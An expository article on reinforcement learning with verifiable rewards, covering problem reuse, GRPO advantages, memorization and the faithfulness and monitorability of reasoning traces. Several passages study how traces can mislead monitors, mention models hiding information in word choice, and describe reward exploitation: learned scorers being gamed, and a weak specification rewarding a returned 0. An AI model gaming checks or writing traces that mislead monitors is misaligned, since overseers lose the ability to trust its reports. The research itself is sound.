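# What reasoning traces learn when reinforcement learning reuses the same problems

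## How a model is trained on a bank of problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model attempts a problem, the program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned judge of earlier methods with a simple checking function. Models trained this way usually write out some working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

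Good problems with reliable answers take a lot of human effort to collect, so a training run often reuses the same ones many times. After enough repetitions, a model may be able to produce an answer without working through the problem, but it may still write out the reasoning. People who oversee AI systems read these reasoning traces for signs of error or misconduct, so they need to know whether the traces still reflect how the model reached its answers. That depends largely on what the training loop rewards.

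### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The training program draws a problem from the bank.
2. The model attempts the problem several times. Each complete attempt, trace and answer together, is a *rollout*. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. A *verifier*, the program that decides whether an answer earns the reward, checks the final answer of each rollout. Typically a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
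4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts that beat the group's average become more probable and the others less probable.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. On math problems, it had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that the verifier could find it. On programming problems, the verifier ran the model's code against test cases. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

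If a stored answer is wrong, this kind of verifier rewards the wrong answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, with a stored answer of 12.8. The true value is the cube root of 2048, about 12.70. Before training, the model ended on 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and on 12.8, the answer that training rewarded, in only 6.3%.

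The usual rule for the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's own average. Each rollout gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

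A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout and a negative one lowers it. (GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(6 × 2)/8, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so there is no training signal.

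Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. The update from one problem equals the standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the correct and the incorrect rollouts. The numbers for a group of eight look like this:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
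|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 8 | none | none | 0 |

The table, read from top to bottom, could be the history of one problem that the model attempts repeatedly. The signal grows until the model succeeds about half the time, then shrinks. If the model solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is one half, 66% when p is 0.95 and 92% when p is 0.99. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of silent groups of eight at 44%.

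A fixed bank therefore provides less training signal as the model masters it. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of problems with all-correct groups kept rising during training. Its method discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Training reaches *saturation* when reward on the training problems has almost stopped rising. After that, most visits to a problem leave the model unchanged.

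The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, favours questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Going by the standard deviation alone, a problem that the model solves seven times in eight gets an update 66% as strong as one it solves half the time. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the figure is 44%. Nearly mastered problems therefore keep influencing the model for longer under GRPO.

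### No reward for the working

In the version of GRPO that scores only outcomes, the advantage depends on whether final answers are correct and is the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout. If a rollout contains a false step but still reaches the right answer, the tokens in the false step get +0.58. The correct steps in a careful derivation get −1.73 if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong.

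Over many rollouts, steps that help produce a correct answer appear more often in the correct rollouts, so training favours them on average. But it equally favours anything else that tends to accompany correct answers, even if it doesn't help produce them.

Guo and colleagues based DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward on final answers, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The main alternative, which *DeepSeekMath* also explored, is process supervision, in which a second model scores each step. Guo and colleagues rejected learned scorers for reasoning tasks, including those that score individual steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit them during long training.

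Some rewards in DeepSeek's pipeline did depend on the trace, though none checked whether the reasoning was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for enclosing its reasoning in the designated tags. The later DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. For general queries, a safety model evaluated the whole response, including the trace.

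### Where the problems come from

The simplest source of problems is a *fixed problem bank*, a finite set of problems with stored answers that training goes through repeatedly. The *reuse factor* is the number of times each problem comes up. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested reuse factors up to 100. Reuse varies widely in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times. Wang and colleagues used a bank of 1,209 problems for some runs and a single problem for others. In the single-problem runs, they filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, for 1,024 attempts per step.

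A second source of problems is a program that writes new ones on demand and can check the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of more than 100 such programs, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graph problems and games. Each has difficulty settings, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word to spell backwards, which researchers can raise as the model improves. *TRON* (2026) applies the same idea to visual reasoning.

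Stojanovski and colleagues say the library eliminates concerns about memorization because no two instances are identical. *Memorization* here means producing an answer because the same problem came up before, by a method that would not solve a changed version of it. The argument is good for single answers but weaker for the template behind them, since a model can still learn a routine that fits one generator's problems and little else. The library's own tests give some reason to worry about this. From easy to hard settings, accuracy on code tasks fell by 71.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 61.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that models may be applying solution templates.

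The evidence is mixed on whether the skill carries over to other problems. After training on generated mathematics, one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, while another, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

In *self-play*, the third source, a model writes the problems as proposer and attempts them as solver. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains the two roles in alternating phases, so the problems change along with the solver. Self-play is attractive because it saves labour; the paper cites one dataset that took five months of human effort. But the answers still have to be checked. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play only moves the work of curation to the checker, which may be a Python interpreter or a majority vote among the model's own answers.

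### Four properties of a trace

To ask what repetition does to traces, one has to say which property of a trace is being measured. This is harder than it should be because papers use the word *faithfulness* for several different things, and two faithfulness scores may have very little to do with each other. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful if the model relied on it, and test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a trace helps a predictor guess the model's answer to a similar question, without editing the trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that leading AI developers also evaluate and report faithfulness in different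 ways.

Four narrower terms are useful for describing a trace. *Readability* is whether a person can understand the trace. *Logical support* is whether its steps justify the final answer; Nwadike and colleagues call this validity. *Causal reliance* is whether the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from the trace.

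An invented example shows how they come apart. A hall has 14 rows of 12 seats, and 23 people sit down. How many seats are free? The model writes:

> 14 rows of 12 make 168 seats. 23 people sit down, and 168 − 23 = 145. The answer is 145.

The trace is readable and its steps justify the answer, but we can't tell by reading it whether the model used those steps. To test this, a researcher could change 168 to 178 and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the model should end on 155. A model that has practised this problem hundreds of times might still write 145. In that case, the original steps logically supported the answer, but the model did not causally rely on them.

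If the trace had instead claimed that 14 rows of 12 make 158 seats and that 158 − 23 = 145, both statements would be false, but the errors would cancel and the final answer would still be correct. The trace would be as readable as before and would still receive the full reward from the verifier, but its steps would no longer logically support the answer.

Monitorability depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer can correctly predict from the original trace that the model subtracts occupied seats. But the same trace also suggests that the model calculated the answer, which misleads an observer who wants to know whether the model recalled it from earlier practice, if the model actually did. A trace that read "I have met this one before, it is 145" would settle that question but would not justify 145.

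A reasoning trace can be hard to read and still contain a correct calculation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved hard problems in traces that mixed English and Chinese. Late in Wang and colleagues' runs on a single problem, the trace for that problem became unintelligible multilingual text that still contained the correct calculation. Davies and Bearman propose grading readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), separately from correctness.

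Conversely, a readable trace with bad logic can get past an automated judge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a panel of three language models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. According to one analysis, null characters hidden in text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The panel accepted this analysis, although the mechanism is impossible because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Across three models, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

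Even when a model's answer causally relies on its trace, a person who takes the words at face value can get the wrong idea. Davies and Bearman describe cases in which a model needs to write the trace because the extra text gives it room to compute, but the words do not describe that computation. A model may also hide information in its choice or order of words.

In a second study, Li, Ma and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority, and a monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning trace was informative.

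## How much repetition helps, and when it starts to harm

The most extreme form of reuse is training on a single problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem in each run and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the best problem, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a bank of 1,209 problems. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% when training on the full bank.

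To choose problems, the researchers first trained the model on the whole problem bank for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied over time. A problem about wind pressure on a sail ranked first, and training on it alone gave 72.8% accuracy. The 73.6% result came from the thirteenth problem, about a circle through three points. The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 points or more. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one has a wrong stored answer and the other is too hard.

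### What happened to the traces

Accuracy on the practised problem came close to 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising long afterwards. With the sail problem, the six-test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and with the circle problem it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

At step 500, the trace for the sail problem was an ordinary solution. By step 1,300, the model was writing longer solutions in a variety of styles. After about 1,400 steps the trace began to break down, and at step 1,860 it opened with a string of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several scripts, with the correct calculation mixed in. The trace for the circle problem broke down similarly after about 1,800 steps.

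The traces stayed readable on test problems. At step 1,860, the model scored 74% on MATH500, and on one cubic equation it tried the rational root theorem, which it had not used in its attempt at step 1,300. The traces on new problems therefore gave no sign of the breakdown on the practised problem, which by itself might have suggested that the model was ruined.

Late in the one-problem runs, the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more common in test traces, while in the run on the full bank they became slightly rarer. We can't tell from these counts whether the model actually checked anything.

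### What a trace must learn to end at 12.8

The sail problem states that pressure P varies jointly with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds:

4 = k × 2 × 8³, so k = 1/256

The question asks for the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds:

32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2048 and V ≈ 12.70

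Before any training, the model usually reached V³ = 2048. Its answers, which included 4, 10.95, 12.70, 13 and the exact form 8∛4, differed only because it handled the cube root differently each time. The model therefore had little physics or algebra left to learn. Training had to change the last line so that the answer matched the stored 12.8.

The untrained model answered 12.8 in 6.3% of samples, so about 64 of the 1,024 rollouts in the first step should earn the reward, spread over roughly 52 of the 128 groups. If only one of a group's eight rollouts earns it, training makes that rollout more likely and the other seven less likely, including any that end in 12.70, which is more accurate. Within 100 steps, nearly every rollout ended in 12.8.

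A trace could reach 12.8 in several ways. It could write V = 8∛4, round ∛4 from 1.587 to 1.6, and multiply. It could also calculate 12.70 but write 12.8, or assert that the cube root of 2048 is 12.8, although 12.8³ is about 2097. All three traces earn the same reward, but only the first logically supports its answer, even though its rounding is crude.

Wang and colleagues also tried other stored answers:

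| Stored answer | Could the model learn to produce it? | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gave it) | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model never gave it) | No | 64.4% |

The gap between 12.8 and 12.7 is too small to mean much, as the same default setup scored 74.0% in another of the paper's comparisons. Rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model could reach, did more damage than offering a reward it could never earn. A plausible explanation is that the model can reach 12.8 by keeping its algebra and changing only the final step, while ending reliably at 4 means overriding the algebra, and that habit spreads to other problems. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured test accuracy and not the steps in the traces.

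Wrong answers did less harm when they were scattered through a larger set of problems. When Wang and colleagues assigned random wrong answers to 60% of the 1,209 training problems, MATH500 accuracy fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 67.8%, below the result of training on the sail problem alone.

### Why learning continues after saturation

Wang and colleagues attribute the model's continued learning from a mastered problem to occasional mistakes. A group of all-correct answers gives no training signal, but their training objective included an entropy bonus, a term that favours varied word choices, so the model still failed sometimes.

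Even a low failure rate gives the model something to learn from when each step contains 128 copies of the problem. If the model succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight contain at least one failure, or about five groups per step. At 99.9%, about one group per step does. A single failure in a group also produces a strong correction. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the part of the update that comes from rewards stayed above zero after step 100.

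They conjecture that the mastered problem then serves as a test for exploration, because the entropy bonus pushes the model towards new ways of writing and the model is penalized for any that lead to a wrong answer. Their ablations fit this account. Without the bonus, test accuracy barely improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8.

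The same account would explain the unreadable traces. The entropy bonus rewards unpredictable words, and the verifier doesn't penalise them as long as the answer is right. If this account is correct, repetition and the bonus together caused the breakdown, and a run without the bonus might never produce it.

Wang and colleagues also ruled out *grokking* as an explanation. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes only much later. This effect depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, but weight decay made almost no difference here. Training on the reward alone brought MATH500 accuracy to 71.8%, and adding weight decay gave 71.4%.

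### How much of the gain is format correction

The untrained model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% ended in repeated text. To see how much of the gain came from fixing this, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer that the verifier could read, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this reward brought MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to match the reference answer.

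Format correction alone can account for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or four-fifths, and for two-thirds of the gain on the six-test average. Results were much the same with the full bank of problems, where training with the format reward gave 65.0% on MATH500.

"Format" is a slightly misleading name for this. Wang and colleagues used a second model, QwQ-32B, to look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not. By this measure the untrained model was correct 35.8% of the time, compared with 36.0% according to the verifier, so it had not been giving correct answers outside the box that the verifier missed. Much of what it learned in training was probably to stop repeating itself and finish.

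Learning the format doesn't explain the remaining 7.4 points. When Wang and colleagues shortened the problem to "Calculate the cube root of 2048", training on it gave 65.4%, no better than training with the format reward. The longer solution to the full problem seems to matter, even though the model could already write most of it.

The models already had much of the ability before this training. Putting the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, without training, raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 59.0%. The same method raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, not far below the 79.2% it reached with training. Contamination, meaning test problems in a model's earlier training data, may also have made answers easier to elicit from Qwen models.

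How much of the gain comes from better formatting depends on the starting model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition problems and raised its MATH500 accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% and format errors from 1.8% to 0.6%, so most of the gain came from better reasoning. The same model reached 79.2% after training on ordinary chat prompts, with a learned judge of response quality and no stored answers, so even a real improvement in reasoning may depend little on which problems are in the bank.

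Other models benefited less from a single problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem, and nearly all of its runs began to deteriorate before step 200. A small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces deteriorated after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer with four or 16.

### Counting the exposure

The model attempted the sail problem 1,433,600 times, with 1,024 rollouts per step for 1,400 steps. If each copy in a batch counts as a visit, the problem received 179,200 visits. In the run on 1,209 problems, with 128 problems per step for 2,000 steps, each problem received about 212 visits.

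By that count the sail problem had about 850 times as much practice, but this exaggerates the difference. The model attempts all 128 copies before training changes it, so they are more like one long visit than 128 separate ones. If each set of 128 counts as one visit, the sail problem had 1,400 visits against 212, less than seven times as many.

Other training runs reused their problems much less. Yin and colleagues went through their 5,000 prompts 15 times, with one attempt per prompt each time. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write verified programs and went through 618 problems about 13 times.

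| Run | Visits per problem | Attempts per visit | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.6 | 16 | about 26 |
| Yin and colleagues, 5,000 prompts | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Tan, 618 problems | 13 | 8 | about 105 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,209 problems, 2,000 steps | 212 | 8 | about 1,700 |
| Wang and colleagues, sail problem, 1,400 steps | 179,200 | 8 | 1,433,600 |

The reuse factor depends on the size of the problem bank, the number of problems used per step, and the length of training. For the *DAPO* recipe, Tan cites a bank of 17,000 problems and 512 problems per step, so each problem returns about every 33 steps.

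### Reuse with the total held fixed

A developer with a fixed training budget must choose between many problems seen once and fewer problems seen repeatedly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested this choice on mathematics problems. Each run used a subset with the same mix of difficulty as the full collection, repeated so that every run trained on the same total number of problems, counting repeats. Each pass through a subset went from easy problems to hard ones.

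Accuracy on 500 held-out problems did not fall significantly at reuse factors up to 25, but overfitting was clear at 100. The threshold could lie anywhere between 25 and 100.

Because the total number of visits was fixed, more reuse also meant fewer problems. With 50,000 visits, for example, a reuse factor of 25 allows 2,000 different problems, while a factor of 100 allows only 500. The drop in performance at 100 could come from the extra repetition, the narrower range of problems, or both. The distinction hardly matters to someone on a fixed budget, but without it the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

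Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems gave a roughly similar result. Test accuracy stopped improving significantly after step 1,000, when each problem had come up about 106 times, and it began to fall before the model had mastered the training problems. The models and settings differ, so the match may be partly coincidence.

A bank overfits at around 100 visits, while a single problem can take many thousands, but these results rest on different comparisons. The one-problem runs did well compared with an untrained model that often failed to finish its answers. The baseline for the high-reuse runs, which did poorly, was training on a wider range of problems. Neither comparison measures the traces on practised problems, so those traces could change a great deal even while a bank stays within the safe range for accuracy.

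Repetition also helps when models learn by copying written solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on traces written by other models. The model scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, after 128 passes through 400 traces than after one pass through 51,200 traces. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every word of its training traces.

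Part of this gain, too, came from learning to finish responses within the length limit. The models finished 24% of their responses after one pass over the data and 89% after 32 passes. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers helped about as much as training on correct ones.

Too much repetition hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its average accuracy peaked at 29.1% at eight passes and fell to 12.4% at 128, with the total number of updates held fixed. But copying traces differs from RLVR, which fixes only the answer. A copied trace is itself the training target, so memorizing the data means memorizing the reasoning word for word.

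### Solved problems that the model loses again

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that many mastered problems don't stay solved. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text, its accuracy on validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising.

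Some of that rise comes from how the measure is defined. A problem that the model solves half the time will eventually be recorded as solved, and it will then count as lost at about half of the later checks.

Their figure for training problems has a similar weakness. They counted a problem as mastered when every rollout in its group was correct. In 269 of 1,275 later reviews of mastered problems, or 21%, the group contained both correct and incorrect rollouts. But if the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 97%, a group of eight rollouts would be mixed in 22% of reviews without any forgetting.

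Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from the same saved model, they had it review one set of mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind the version that reviewed immediately in the share of problems it still solved on all 16 attempts.

Between repetitions of a mastered problem, updates from other problems probably degrade the model's solution, because the mastered problem no longer provides a training signal to preserve it. Once the model starts to fail on the problem occasionally, the signal returns, and the next repetition can repair the damage.

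Qin and colleagues built a review schedule on this idea. Every fifth step, up to a tenth of the batch came from a queue of mastered problems. These reviews made up about 2% of training and raised average accuracy on eight image-and-text tests from 60.3% to 64.1%. Raising the share to 4% or 10% did not improve accuracy further, possibly because reviews replaced new problems.

### Training past the peak

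The evidence from formal verification is more suggestive of harm from repetition, though it is weaker than it first appears. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematically whether a program meets a written specification. The reward was 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled.

Average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 after 11.3 passes through the problem bank, then fell to 0.539 after 13.2. Over the same stretch, reward on the training problems rose from 0.595 to 0.752. Tan interprets this as overfitting.

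The drop in held-out reward could be chance. With one attempt at each of 265 problems, the average varies by about 0.03 between checks by chance alone, and the peak is the highest of about a hundred checks. The growing gap between training and held-out reward is more suggestive, though each training batch contained only 16 problems.

Weak specifications make the run even harder to interpret. One problem's specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model could earn the full reward by returning 0. Training reward may have risen partly because the model got better at exploiting gaps like this one, which it could do without remembering any particular problem.

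Tan then filtered out poorly specified tasks and trained on 919 problems from a wider collection. Held-out reward peaked at 0.247 after 5.7 passes and fell to 0.097 after 7.1. That drop is too large to be chance, but reward on the training problems also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. A model that had memorized its training problems would have kept scoring well on them, so memorization is an unlikely cause.

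## When the model memorizes answers but still writes reasoning

A model has memorized a problem when its answer depends on having met that exact problem, so its method fails once the problem changes. High reward on practised problems doesn't show memorization, because a model that has learned to solve them gets the same reward as one that has stored their answers. If a model practises cubic equations and can then solve new ones, it has learned a method that carries over. A model that answers 0 to everything has a useless method, but it hasn't memorized anything, because its answer doesn't depend on having met the problem.

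The most direct test is to change the problem. If the hall in the earlier example had 15 rows of seats instead of 14, the answer would be 157. A model that calculates should get the new answer, while one that has memorized the old answer may still give 145. Making similar changes to problems the model has never practised would help show whether the change itself causes errors. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) notes that performance often drops substantially on newer, less exposed or expert-level problems. That is weaker evidence of memorization, because such problems may be harder as well as less familiar.

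A second test is to train on wrong answers. No sound calculation gives 4 for the sail problem, so a model that learns to answer 4 must produce that answer some other way. But instead of memorizing the answer, it may have learned a bad method that it would also apply to other problems.

The third test is to look for correct answers whose traces don't support them. It is the easiest to run on many traces but the least conclusive, because a model can recall an answer and still write a flawless derivation, and because poor support can have causes other than memorization. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search agents, models that look up information before answering, often reasoned unfaithfully after training on outcomes alone, even when their answers were correct.

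### Whether a yes-or-no reward can carry an answer

One might doubt that RLVR can make a model memorize anything, because it provides so little feedback. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that ordinary pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives it a single number, often just right or wrong, at the end of a very long rollout. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this provides about one bit of information per rollout, or 5.3 million bits over all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

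But answers are short. Picking one answer out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If a model succeeds with probability p, the reward for one rollout carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

One rollout carries at most 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, and less otherwise. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of k times this amount for k rollouts of one problem.

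Wang and colleagues' 2,000-step run on 1,209 problems produced about 2 million rollouts, or 1,694 per problem. Storing all the answers at 10 bits each would take about 12,000 bits. The rewards could carry far more:

| Success rate | Most bits per rollout | Most bits per problem | Most bits for the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,694 | 2,048,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 137 | 165,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 19 | 23,000 |

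The last row describes a model that guesses blindly among 1,000 answers. A failure rules out one candidate and gives almost no information, while the first success gives the full 10 bits, because the rewarded rollout contains the answer and training makes that rollout more likely. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁹⁴, or about 82%, over 1,694 blind guesses, but under 3% over the 26 or so attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made at each problem. Repeating a problem many times therefore makes the model much more likely to find an answer that it rarely produces.

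This arithmetic shows only that memorization is possible. It assumes that training uses every bit of the reward, and it doesn't show what the model will use those bits for. The rewards in Wang and colleagues' run could have encoded the answers many times over, yet the model still hadn't mastered the bank after 2,000 steps.

### How much the model actually stores

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) directly measured how much an adapter stores. They attached adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One adapter trained with GRPO on 2,000 three-digit additions, making three passes with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Another trained on the written answers to the same additions. Both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly more.

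The researchers then measured how much better each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than the answers to unseen additions. They subtracted the same figure for adapters trained on other additions, to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, or about 0.03 bits for each of the 2,000 problems, while training on written answers stored about 193 bits. GRPO's total is far too small for a table of answers, though memorizing them would have helped little because the model could already do most of the sums.

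In a second task, Tan and colleagues also planted secrets that the model could learn only from training, such as a random two-digit code belonging to a named user. Training on written answers stored 92% of the information in these codes, while GRPO stored none. The model made 1,536 attempts at a code planted 64 times, and at most ten were right. Blind guessing among two-digit codes would have been right about 15 times, but the model often answered with something other than a two-digit code.

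RLVR can therefore store an answer only if the model already produces it sometimes. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their model could learn to answer 4 but never 929725. Even so, after only three passes, the code that the model guessed correctly ten times had become about half a bit easier to predict. A run with hundreds of passes might well have stored it.

A gain in reasoning may need almost no storage. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 26 bytes in all, and raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. The answers to the 7,500 training problems would take about 75,000 bits at 10 bits each, and 26 bytes is only 208 bits, so the gain can't come from a stored table of answers. In another setup, the untrained model already scored 88.2% and training 13 parameters brought it to 91.8%, so some of the 15-point gain may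 be due to format. A full-sized update could store answers alongside whatever improves the reasoning.

### Practising eight problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that some models memorize under RLVR while others learn. They trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

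Before training, each model made 16 attempts at every candidate problem, and the researchers kept only problems with at least one success and one failure. The model therefore already produced every answer in its bank sometimes, so it could in principle memorize them through RLVR. Each run lasted 496 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That comes to 31,744 attempts at each problem for a bank of eight problems and 124 for a bank of 2,048.

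Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run:

saturation step = first t for which reward(t) ≥ 0.99 × maximum reward

They leave the last 50 steps out of the search. Because the threshold depends on the run's own maximum, a model can saturate without solving every problem. These are the results for eight mathematics problems:

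| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 gain by saturation | Best later change on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 points | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 points | +0.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 points | −1.9 |

(The paper also gives 42.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain in another place.)

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model whose reward climbs slowly has time to learn patterns that transfer, while a model that saturates quickly has memorized. Results with different numbers of training problems seem to support this. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models did about as well on the main tests with eight problems as with 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 for meaningful gains. But at step 55, the Llama run on 2,048 mathematics problems scored no higher on the mathematics tests than the run on eight, and the larger set helped only later.

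Saturation speed predicts gains less reliably in the other domains. With eight science problems, Llama saturated at step 61 and Qwen2.5-1.5B at step 161, but they gained similar amounts, 11.9 and 13.3 points, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. On graph puzzles, an 8B Llama model saturated at step 29 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150. The Llama model gained slightly more on one type of held-out puzzle (10.1 points against 8.3) and far less on the other (1.8 against 19.8).

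The comparison is also uneven from the start, because the Qwen models are base models, while the Llama models had already gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and present answers properly. Rahman and colleagues chose instruction-tuned Llama models because the base versions didn't reliably follow the required format. The Qwen models therefore had more to gain from learning the format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for giving a readable answer, its MATH500 accuracy rose by 29.4 points, almost the same as its gain here. The two papers score the test differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but some of the gap between Qwen and Llama probably has nothing to do with memorization.

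### Learning the wrong answers

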